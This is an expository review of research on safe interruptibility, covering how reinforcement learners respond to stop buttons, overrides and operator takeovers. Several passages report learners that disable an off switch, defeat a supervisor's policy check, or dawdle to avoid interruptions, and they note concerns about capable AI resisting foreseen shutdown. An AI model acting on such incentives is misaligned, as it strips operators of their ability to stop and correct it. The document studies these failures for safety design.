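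Some researchers deliberately reduce a robot's future reward after it violates a constraint. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot keeps moving after a violation, but the algorithm multiplies its later reward by exp(−λc), where c is the size of the violation. With λc = 0.7, one violation roughly halves all later reward. The designers choose this factor and can adjust it, whereas an operator who stops a robot can impose a similar loss without knowing it.

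### When a time limit belongs to the task

Ordinary time limits raise the same problem without any human operator. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% risk of a crash. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1.

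With unlimited time, queueing always gets the car to its destination, while overtaking at every step succeeds in (8/9)⁹ ≈ 35% of runs. With a limit of nine steps, queueing succeeds in 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.2% of runs and overtaking in 0.8⁹ ≈ 13%. The limit makes overtaking the better choice despite its danger, just as P's limit favours quick work.

Whether the car should learn this depends on where the limit comes from. If the exit really closes after nine steps, the limit is part of the task, and Pardo and colleagues recommend letting the algorithm see the remaining time. In their experiments, an algorithm that could see it learned to take more risks only when it needed to, while one that couldn't settled on various poor mixtures of the two actions. If the limit only divides training into convenient pieces, they recommend counting the estimated value beyond the cut-off, the same correction that Pronovost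 and colleagues apply to interruptions. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

P's 40-second limit may come from the task, for example because a conveyor belt carries the next item past at that point, or it may come from P getting restless. A robot that learns to hurry has learned a requirement of its job in the first case, but only how long P will wait in the second.

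### What the numbers depend on

The constructed example gives the robot one job per episode. If it could start another job as soon as it finished, 120 seconds would be enough for two careful jobs or six quick ones. Suppose each finished job earns 1 and E's first stop still ends the episode. Careful work then earns 0.98 + 0.98² ≈ 1.94 on average, and quick work earns 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁶ ≈ 2.95, so quick work earns more even with the operator who cares only about errors. Discounting also favours quick work. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the single-job values under E become 0.59 for careful work and 0.65 for quick work, the same as when E was often called away.

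The length of an episode can also affect which behaviour earns the most reward. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues replace the −1 for an interruption with a reward of 1 for every step without one. Their runs never end, so this adds the same amount to every policy and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the constructed example, finishing the job ends the episode, so the new reward favours slower behaviour. With 1 for each uninterrupted second, P's robot earns 20 for quick work and 40 for careful work or standing still. It does best by dawdling until P stops it.

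The example also assumes that an interruption has no after-effects. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose controller relies on a memory of recent traffic. While another system or a pilot flies the drone, the memory keeps updating from manoeuvres the controller didn't choose. They found that this raised the risk of a collision after the controller took over again. Their best redesigned controller had 74% fewer of these collisions than the standard one. The controllers weren't learning from the interruptions, but in a robot that was, the same effect would mean that each interruption harmed later work as well as cutting short the current job.

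Finally, the operator in the example only stops the robot and never finishes the job. Suppose instead that P takes over at 40 seconds and completes the work, and the algorithm credits the robot with a finished job. Careful work, quick work and standing still then all earn 1, so the robot can wait for P to do the job. To avoid a similar risk, Q-OIL gives no bonus to the steps before a takeover, where it would reinforce the actions that made the person step in.

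## Learning algorithms that disregard interruptions and algorithms that adapt to them

If the reward is right, a robot should value each behaviour as though nobody would interrupt it. But a robot under supervision has no data from uninterrupted operation. Orseau and Armstrong worked out when a learning algorithm can still find the best uninterrupted behaviour. Q-learning already does, and Sarsa needs only a small change.

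### Imposing the interruption on the robot's actions

The warehouse robot learns about shutdowns as part of its environment, as it would about a locked door. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a change to the robot's actions. When someone presses the button, a different policy temporarily chooses the robot's movements, but each movement has the same effects as before, so whatever the robot learns about those effects stays true after the interruptions end.

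They describe an interruption by a triple (I, θ, π^INT). I(s), a number between 0 and 1, expresses whether an interruption should begin in state s, for example because a signal has arrived from the operator's remote control. π^INT is the takeover behaviour. θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the robot complies. The probability that the robot takes action a is then

θ · I(s) · π^INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

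where π is the policy it is learning. With I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the robot follows the takeover behaviour nine times out of ten and its own policy the tenth time.

A learning policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every I and every π^INT, some schedule exists on which θ rises to 1 and

V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

Here V is the expected return from wherever the interrupted robot has ended up, if no further interruptions occur. The definition doesn't penalize the algorithm when a takeover leaves the robot in a bad position, because the best policy has to start from the same position. In a weaker version, the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time.

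*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" in a more practical sense, to mean human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent through mechanisms that it can't tamper with. This definition sets a requirement for the mechanisms, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's sets one for how the agent learns. A robot with a tamper-proof button can still learn to stay indoors, where nobody presses it.

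### A robot that earns more by avoiding the button

Orseau and Armstrong use a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show that maximising reward is not enough. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the robot in state 1. In state 2, action a also earns 1, while action b earns nothing. Interruptions happen only in state 2 and make the robot take action b.

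Always a, no interruptions: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Always a, θ = 0.5 or more: at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

Always b in state 1: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The second figure is a high estimate, because it assumes that the robot earns 1 at every step after the second. Even so, once θ reaches 0.5, the robot earns more by staying in state 1. If it learns to stay there and the operator then goes home, it will keep earning 1.8 indefinitely when it could earn 2. So a robot that learns to maximize its reward under interruption is not safely interruptible.

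Q-learning avoids this because its target uses the value of the best next action. In state 1, the target settles at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b. Neither value depends on θ. When an interruption forces action b in state 2, Q-learning correctly records that b earns nothing there. Its estimate for a in state 2 doesn't change, because the robot didn't try a.

Sarsa's target uses the robot's real next action, which with θ = 0.5 is the forced action b on at least half of the visits to state 2. There, b is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a at most 2, so the target for entering state 2 averages at most

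1 + 0.5 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1.75

Staying in state 1 is worth at least 1.8, so Sarsa's robot learns to stay.

*Safe Sarsa*, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, draws the next action a′ from the robot's own policy and uses it in the target, even if an interruption made the robot do something else. As the robot's own policy comes to favour a in state 2, the target rises to 2, just as in Q-learning. The change requires only one extra random draw per step.

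### How often the robot has to ignore the button

Q-learning's estimate for action a in state 2 only becomes accurate if the robot takes that action often enough. An operator who interrupted every visit to state 2 would prevent this. The proofs therefore require the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often, while gradually exploring less and settling on the actions that look best. The scheme needs θ because, as long as θ is below 1, the robot sometimes ignores the button and does what it would have done anyway.

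θ must also rise to 1, or the button would never become reliable, and it must rise slowly. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the robot explores on its nth visit to a state with probability c/√n and has θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are at most 1. Take a state with two actions in which the operator always presses the button. The chance that the robot tries a particular action there of its own accord is at least

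½ × c/√n × c′/√n = cc′/2n

The sum of these chances over all visits grows without limit, but very slowly. With c = c′ = 1, they guarantee an average of about seven tries in the first million visits.

The other schedule sets θ = 1 − c′/log t, where t is the total number of steps. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the robot still ignores about 7% of button presses after a million steps, and it takes about 10⁴³ steps for this to drop below 1%. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows the learning. Either way, a robot that ignores some presses does not meet the ISO standard for emergency stops. Orseau and Armstrong do not settle whether θ could rise faster.

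The problem is less severe when the operator sometimes fails to interrupt. If a person interrupts on only 90% of visits to a state, the robot can explore on the remaining 10% even with θ = 1, and it learns about that state from the visits the operator missed.

### Modified actions and four objectives

Langlois and Everitt generalised the construction by adding a function to the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The function, P_A(a|π,s), gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The result is a *modified-action Markov decision process*. P_A can describe an operator's override, a worn motor, a rule that blocks certain actions, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the robot move. Langlois and Everitt call the policy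 the robot has learned its virtual policy and the policy it actually carries out its empirical policy.

If nothing modifies the actions, the usual ways of defining the best policy all agree. Under modification they come apart:

| Objective | Algorithm | What the estimate uses | Effect of interruptions on the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | The total reward that a whole policy collects | Adapts to them fully |
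| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best next action | Disregards them |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from the learned policy | Disregards them |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | The next action that the robot executes | Adapts to later ones, disregards the present one |

Evolution strategies make random changes to a policy and move it towards the versions that collect more reward. Virtual Sarsa is another name for Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa.

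Empirical Sarsa partly disregards interruptions and partly adapts to them. For example, an operator might block a delivery robot whenever it tries to cut across a lawn. At the edge of the lawn, the robot ranks the shortcut by what it would be worth if it could take it, so it keeps trying. But it values the road leading to the lawn by what happened when it reached the lawn, where its attempt was blocked, so it may learn to take another road.

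Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the robot gains by steering towards states in which modifications constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off switch beforehand. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it gains by changing its present action, or how its policy looks to an inspector, to avoid triggering the modification. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, Empirical Sarsa creates only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither.

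This corrects an explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which attributed such differences to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which learns off-policy. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, yet they can end up with different policies. Whether Virtual Sarsa is truly on-policy is debatable, because it evaluates a policy that the robot is not quite following. Settling that requires knowing which action goes into the target, and that already determines the outcome without the label.

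Langlois and Everitt derive the two incentives from causal diagrams. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show that one such diagram can fit two systems with different incentives if it leaves out how some parts of the system depend on others, and they list Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications this calls into question. If an operator grew more lenient after watching the robot for a week, that would probably be a dependence of this kind. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and the two kinds of Sarsa don't use the diagrams, so the criticism doesn't affect them.

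### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues built two small grid worlds that test these differences. In the Off-Switch test, a robot must pass through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. In the corridor, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the robot in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off to one side disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, gives the direct route as 8 steps, for a total of 42 points, and the detour over the button as 12 steps, for 38.

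A robot that leaves the button alone therefore averages ½ × 42 + ½ × (−100) = −29, while one that presses it always gets 38. Leike and colleagues score safety only on episodes without an interruption, where pressing the button loses 4 points. A safely interruptible robot should take the direct route.

In the Whisky and Gold test, a robot heading for a gold coin worth 50 can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. If it drinks, 90% of its actions become random and it takes far longer to reach the gold. Here a sensible robot takes this change in its behavior into account and walks around the flask.

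Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both tests. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. Some Virtual Sarsa runs wavered late in the Off-Switch test, probably because of a fixed learning rate. No algorithm passed both tests, because one requires taking modifications into account and the other requires ignoring them. In a further test, a supervisor checked the robot's policy in simulation. Evolution strategies learned a policy that defeated the check, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not adapt to it, so the flaw in their reward remained visible.

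An algorithm can pass both tests if its designers choose what the robot's log records. Suppose the drunken robot chooses to go right but lurches left. If the log records "left", Q-learning learns the effect of going left and credits the whisky with five points and no drawback. Q-learning learns that going right often fails after drinking, and counts this against the whisky, only if the log records "right". Designers should therefore log the executed action when a person overrides the robot, and the intended action when the robot has damaged itself. The robot must then be able to tell a person's override from a fault of its own, such as a slipping wheel. According to Langlois and Everitt, this also works only if the way the action is modified depends on nothing about the policy except what it would do in the current state.

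Whether a learning algorithm updates the value of the action the robot proposed or the action the interruption imposed determines whether the robot treats an interruption as part of its task. Programmers can mistakenly choose either one. Leike and colleagues had to change their own software for the Off-Switch test so that it updated the value of the imposed action.

Other designs handle the off switch without relying on the update rule. In *Parenting* (2019), a person compares clips of the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns from those preferences instead of a reward for speed. After 50 comparisons, it pressed the button in none of 100 trials. The method assumes that the person never prefers a clip in which the robot avoids an interruption, so the person has to notice the button and understand what it does. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose continuing an interrupted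 episode in simulation, where the learner keeps collecting reward while the real machine obeys the operator. The robot loses no reward that it could learn from, but it needs a simulator accurate enough to substitute for the real world.

### Deep and policy-gradient learners

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover *tabular* learning, which stores a separate number for every combination of state and action. A robot with a camera has too many states for that, so it estimates the numbers with a neural network, in which an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

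Leike and colleagues tried two deep learners on the Off-Switch test. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, while A2C pressed the button. A2C is a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward.

Rainbow's behaviour depended on a setting that few people would connect with safety. Its standard version adds up the rewards of several steps before it turns to its own estimate, as in

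r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ max Q

The rewards r₁ and r₂ depend on what the robot actually did, including anything an override made it do. Leike and colleagues used single steps because with three steps Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Using three steps would presumably also make the estimates reflect the reward lost to interruptions. An engineer who used three steps to speed up training could therefore turn a robot that disregards its off switch into one that disables the switch.

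*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyzes how overrides affect policy gradients. Let g(s) be the probability of an override in state s. The robot's policy affects the executed action only in the remaining share of cases, 1 − g(s), so the average learning signal from that state shrinks in proportion. When g(s) = 1, the signal disappears and the policy learns nothing about how to act in that state.

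Masking resembles disregarding interruptions, but the mask covers only the interrupted steps. The robot chose its own actions on the earlier steps, and the method evaluates those actions by the reward that followed, which the interruption reduced. This is probably why A2C pressed the button.

Conrad and colleagues deliberately used a mask of this kind when they trained their drone controllers. They raised the share of episodes with an interruption from zero to one half over the first two million steps, so that the controller could first learn ordinary flying. They left the interrupted steps out of the main policy update because the controller hadn't chosen those manoeuvres, but they trained the critic on the whole flight. The critic's estimates therefore include the reward lost to interruptions, and nothing in the method prevents a controller from learning to avoid them. The controller had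 no way to avoid them in this training, because they began at random times whatever the drone did, but it would have a way if an operator interrupted in response to how the drone flew.

Frequent overrides can also stop a deep learning system from improving. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a learner had to move a cart to a target position while a safety controller steered it towards a fixed point. When the safety controller took over often, the critic's errors grew rapidly and the policy stopped improving. The proposed explanation is that the critic was extrapolating to actions for which it had too little data. Smoothly blending the two controllers, instead of switching between them, kept learning stable.

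One would expect that failure when the robot no longer tries every action. In a table, an action the robot never tries keeps its starting value, while in a network its value drifts with the values of similar actions. Q-learning is especially prone to this failure because its target uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, which tends to be an overestimate. Using this maximum lets Q-learning disregard interruptions, but it also makes Q-learning depend on estimates of what would have happened without them.

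Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-gradient methods in general are safely interruptible or can easily be made so. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest such method, in one experiment. The learner chose among three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, and a modification made it more likely to pull the levers its policy favoured least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the lever worth 1, as if nothing interfered, and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies mostly chose the lever worth −1 and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better levers and earned −0.54, so it neither disregarded the modification nor gained from adapting to it. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account to future work. The 2026 papers on masks and critics don't supply one, because they measure how well a robot learns its task under overrides, not whether it learns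 to avoid them.

### Several robots at once

A robot can also learn from interruptions of other robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because it loses less reward from following closely than from Adam's braking. Although Bob has never interrupted either car, his car now keeps Adam from braking, even when there is snow on the road.

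With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues don't compare the robots with an optimum. They define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by two conditions instead. The robots must still try every action in every state infinitely often as θ rises to 1, and the probability distribution of the next update, given the current estimates, state and action, must not depend on θ.

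Q-learning satisfies both conditions if each robot explores enough, observes what all the others do, and learns values for combinations of actions. Bob's car then keeps separate values for closing up while Adam brakes and for closing up while Adam drives on. Adam's habits affect how often Bob's car updates each value, but not what the update contains.

If each robot sees only its own actions, Q-learning no longer satisfies the second condition. In the paper's counterexample, two robots each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions push the first robot towards 0 and the second towards 1. Say the second robot currently prefers 1 and explores with probability ε. When the first robot chooses 0, it earns the reward only if the second happens to choose 0 as well, which has probability

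(ε/2) × (1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions and 1% at θ = 0.9. What the first robot learns about its own action depends on how often people interrupt the second robot.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this problem by signaling to every robot whether an operator interrupted any of them during a step. The robots then don't learn from the interrupted steps. Deleting interrupted episodes can bias a robot's estimates, as the previous section described, but this method deletes only single steps, and in their model the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on how the step turns out. Real operators may break that assumption. If an operator presses the button because a gripper just slipped, and the step with the slip is logged as interrupted, the robot won't learn from the slip.

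Exploration also becomes harder with each added robot. In the worst case that El Mhamdi and colleagues consider, the robots learn about a new combination only when all of them explore at once and none responds to an interruption. For three robots with ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, that happens in one step in a million. The researchers expect real operators to interrupt less, which would allow faster schedules. Their proofs also don't cover neural networks. They worry that a network may fit too closely to the states into which interruptions push the robots, and suggest more frequent replay of experiences from long after the last interruption.

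### What a robot misses when it disregards interruptions

A robot ought to plan for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention one that comes every night at 2 am and lasts an hour, or one that the operator announces in advance. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should first finish its task or put down what it is carrying. A robot that acts as though no interruption will ever come will still be carrying its load when the interruption starts. Orseau and Armstrong left this case open and thought it might need a completely different solution.

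Safe interruptibility also doesn't guarantee that the robot will cope when it gets control back, because the definition compares the robot with the best policy only in the long run. In one of Conrad and colleagues' tests, a human operator took over a simulated drone once per flight. In about 65% of cases, the standard controller then failed a mission that it completed when nobody interfered. The redesigned controllers, which receive a signal that an override has taken place, failed in 21 to 25% of cases. So a robot may need a signal that it was interrupted to fly well afterwards, even if it shouldn't learn to avoid interruptions.

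In *Interruptibility*, a short wiki article from 2017, Yudkowsky objects that the approach only changes what happens after an actual interruption, and so doesn't help with a more capable AI that foresees a shutdown and realises that it must keep running to reach its goal. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for a very capable, idealised agent that no computer could run. Given a list of deterministic computable worlds, this agent acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience so far, and occasionally explores. But no world on the list includes the interruptions, so the agent never plans for one. The proof therefore doesn't cover Yudkowsky's case, a machine that knows about its own interruption code. The off-switch game, a model in which a robot may have its own reason to permit a shutdown, addresses that case more directly.

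For today's robots, the more pressing problem is that a robot that disregards interruptions may keep causing them. In the two-state world, it keeps entering state 2 however often the operator interrupts. As θ approaches 1, it earns at most 1.5 instead of the 1.8 it could earn by staying away, and the operator has to press the button on every visit. Orseau and Armstrong would accept this, since by assumption the robot should be in state 2.

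Assuming a correct reward doesn't fully justify disregarding interruptions. Consider a robot whose shortest route includes a staircase. Its reward correctly includes a large penalty for falling, but an attentive operator stops it at the top step every time. Because it never falls, it never receives the penalty, and the interruptions are its only safe evidence about the stairs. If it disregards them, it has no reason to change its route. In the proofs, the robot ignores some presses of the stop button, which would eventually correct its estimate, but only after some falls. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the robot can get from any state back to any other, which it can't do if a fall breaks it.

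## Using interruptions as the reward

The robot at the top of the staircase would have a reason to change its route if each interruption reduced its reward. Several research groups have built learning systems that work this way. The early systems also used a task reward, but later ones dropped it, so the operator's decisions about when to step in became the only description of the task.

### A penalty on top of the game score

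In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a program to learn video games without ever making certain mistakes. In Pong, they declared it a catastrophe if the program's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched every frame of the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the program proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty instead of that step's reward. On every other step, it earned the ordinary game score. The penalty counts against the action the program proposed, so the program learns to treat the interruption as a consequence of its own choice.

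Nobody can watch the millions of frames that such a program needs, so the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the program still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

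The researchers also tried the penalty without the blocking. The program then avoided catastrophes most of the time, but the rate didn't seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games. In Pong, the remaining catastrophes can't have been a sensible trade-off, because the penalty was larger than anything the program could win in a game. They continued because the network, as long as it kept learning, could forget what the penalties had taught it and then had to incur them again. Even after mastering Pong, a program still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in a hundred episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and made it always choose its most probable action. A robot that rarely provokes an interruption may therefore still need someone watching.

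Rare interruptions also make it expensive to collect examples of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the watching time as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the program trying to enter the forbidden zone took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and one attempt every 166 frames. Once the program had learned to avoid the zone, it made an attempt only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

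### A car that learned from its safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of signal to teach a real car to follow a lane. The car, a small electric two-seater with one forward-facing camera, drove on 250 metres of private road. Its reward at each step was its forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took control. A takeover carried no separate penalty, so the car lost only the reward it would have collected by driving on.

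Speed summed over time is distance, so the car was learning to get as far as possible before a takeover. The discount factor of 0.9 made it rather short-sighted, since a takeover 22 steps ahead counted only a tenth as much as an immediate one. The car gained nothing by standing still to avoid takeovers, because standing still earned no reward. Driving faster earned more reward, but the researchers also ended a run if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

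The best version first compressed each camera image into a short description. After 11 training runs, which took 15 minutes, it drove the whole road without a takeover. A version that learned from the raw images still needed one takeover after 35 runs. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 takeovers. These are the best results for each version on the road where the car had trained, so they show that the signal can teach a car one road quickly, but not how well it would drive on another.

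The researchers first tuned their method in a simulator, where they found that "conservative termination leads to a better policy". They give no figures, but the remark suggests that a stricter interruption rule improved what the car learned. Some takeovers had nothing to do with the car's driving, and usually happened because someone else wanted to use the road. For these, the researchers built an "undo" function that discarded the run and restored the network to its earlier state. The same function would have helped the warehouse robot whose owner brought it in from the rain, if someone had remembered to use it.

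Kendall and colleagues point out that a car rewarded this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. They suggest making the reward depend on route instructions. They also expect the training signal to weaken as the car improves and takeovers become rarer, a problem Saunders and colleagues had met in Pong.

### Predicting disengagements on the sidewalk

The sidewalk robot that Kahn and colleagues trained with LaND had no task reward at all. A neural network receives the current camera image and a sequence of steering commands that the robot might carry out next. For each command in the sequence, it predicts the probability that the monitor will have switched off the robot's autonomy by then. A planner compares thousands of sequences and gives each one a cost:

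sum of the predicted probabilities + α × (sum of the squared deviations from the desired heading)

The robot carries out the first command of the best-scoring sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. The second term of the score is used to choose a direction at junctions. The test routes had no junctions, so the researchers set α to 0 and the planner scored sequences only on disengagements.

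In training, the researchers assumed that a disengaged robot would stay disengaged whatever it did next, so an early disengagement carries a larger penalty than a late one. In a ten-step plan, for example, each disengaged step adds 1 to the penalty. A disengagement that is sure to happen at step 9 has a penalty of 2, for steps 9 and 10. A 30% risk of disengagement at step 3 has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the planner chooses the sure disengagement at step 9. Planning again after every step makes this choice less reckless, because the robot may find a way to avoid the disengagement before step 9.

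Disengagements made up less than 6% of the recorded points. To keep the network from neglecting them, the researchers made half of the sequences in each training batch end in a disengagement. This probably makes the predicted probabilities too high, but with α at 0 the planner only uses them to rank the sequences.

The robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements on 2.3 km of sidewalk it had never seen, or about 26 disengagements in total. A network trained by imitation averaged 13.4 metres, and the researchers' version of Kendall's method averaged 2.0.

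Both comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. The imitation network learned from the same recordings, minus the stretches within two metres of a disengagement, so it mostly copied the robot's own driving. A skilled human's driving might have taught it more. Kendall's group had not published its code, so Kahn and colleagues assembled a version from existing software. They gave it a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, while the original had used speed. They also trained it on stored recordings, while Kendall's car had learned from its own fresh attempts. The resulting 2.0 metres is worse than the roughly nine metres the robot averaged while collecting the data, so it is weak evidence about the original method.

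In a second test, the robot drove 1.3 km of new sidewalk, trained on the data from that drive, and then drove the same route again. Its average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, as disengagements fell from about 13 to about 6. If disengagements occur independently and the robot had not improved, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in six. Any improvement may also be specific to this route, because the robot had trained on it.

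The monitor's three reasons for disengaging the robot (obstacles, the street and driveways) cover only part of what people want from a sidewalk robot. They don't require it to make progress or keep a polite distance from pedestrians. The robot made progress because the planner controlled only the steering and couldn't stop it. If the monitor had also disengaged the robot whenever it brushed past someone, the same software would have learned to behave differently around pedestrians. A delivery robot, which has to turn into driveways, would need a monitor with a different rule.

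### Learning only from when the expert steps in

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, also uses no task reward, but it lets the person correct the robot as well as stop it. The only reward is −1, given for the step just before an interruption. An off-policy algorithm then learns from everything the robot and the person did.

The algorithm lowers the value of the earlier steps that lead to an interruption, as well as the last one. The researchers' robot arm makes ten decisions per second, and the discount factor is 0.99. If tilting a peg makes an interruption certain two seconds later, the tilt has a value of −0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.82, not much better than the −1 for the final mistake. Similarly, when the safety driver brakes at the last moment, RLIF lowers the value of the driving that made the braking necessary, and it doesn't have to copy the braking.

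The main alternative is *DAgger*, a family of imitation methods in which the robot acts, an expert supplies better actions for the situations it gets into, and the robot learns to copy those actions. In HG-DAgger, the variant closest to RLIF, the expert decides when to take over. A robot trained with either method tends to pick up the expert's clumsiness.

RLIF needs the expert's timing to be good instead. The simulated expert follows the Q-value gap rule described earlier, with a threshold δ, so it is more likely to interrupt after a bad action. For their proof, Luo and colleagues also assume that the expert's own behaviour would not call for an interruption by the expert's own standard. They then derive two limits on how far the robot can fall short of the best possible return:

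RLIF: the smaller of (best − judge) and (best − expert), plus δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: (best − expert), plus δε/(1 − γ)

"Expert" is the return the expert earns by acting, and "judge" is the return of the policy behind the expert's judgement. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from what the expert would do. For RLIF, ε instead measures departures from what the judge would do if those are more frequent. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the judge's policy earns 95 and the expert earns 60. With δ = 0.4, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 20. RLIF then falls short of the best return by at most 25, and DAgger by at most 60.

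Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But the result compares two worst cases, and a better worst case doesn't guarantee a better outcome on a particular task. The proof also shows that the robot's return differs from the expert's by no more than the last term, so in the example the robot can't beat the expert by more than 20. If a robot greatly outperforms its expert, the last term must be large, which makes the guarantee weak.

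### Good judges and poor actors

In the simulations, the robots greatly outperformed their experts. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a robot hand turning a pen and on two walking robots, with experts of varying skill. The pen scores are success rates in per cent, and a score of 100 for the walking robots equals that of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, Q-value gap rule | RLIF, random interruptions | HG-DAgger |
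|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot trained with an expert that could barely walk learned to walk as well as the reference when the expert interrupted by the gap rule, but only as well as the expert when the interruptions were random. Luo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the timing of interruptions carries information about the task.

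Surprisingly, the robot's score on the walker stayed close to the expert's even when interruptions were random. With experts that scored about 110, 70 and 20, it scored 107, 76 and 19. This is probably because only the robot's own steps can lead to an interruption, while the expert's steps earn 0. The algorithm can therefore learn to prefer the expert's actions, and so imitate the expert, even when the timing is meaningless. That would explain why random interruptions worked on the walker with a good expert but not with a poor one. It would also mean that RLIF doesn't learn from timing alone.

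The timing of interruptions also affects imitation learning. HG-DAgger scored 54 with the best walker expert, but 113 when that expert took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps. This was slightly more than RLIF's 109, so RLIF's advantage depends on having an expert who is better at judging than at acting.

The walker experts in the table had an excellent judge, one trained on data from a policy that scored about 110. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with judges trained on worse policies, the robot's score fell:

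| Expert's own score | Judge from a policy at 10 | Judge from a policy at 60 | Judge from a policy at 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| about 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The robot learned more from a poor actor with good judgment (103) than from a good actor with poor judgment (79, although that figure varied widely between runs). This supports the idea behind RLIF, but it also shows how much the method depends on the operator's judgment. The novices in the tunnel study, who stepped in early and gained little by it, may have been closer to the poor judges than to the good one.

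Turning interruptions into a reward is simple, but how well a robot learns from that reward also depends on the learning algorithm. Under the same gap rule, IQL, another off-policy algorithm, scored an average of 38 on the walker instead of 104, and 27 on the hopper instead of 109.

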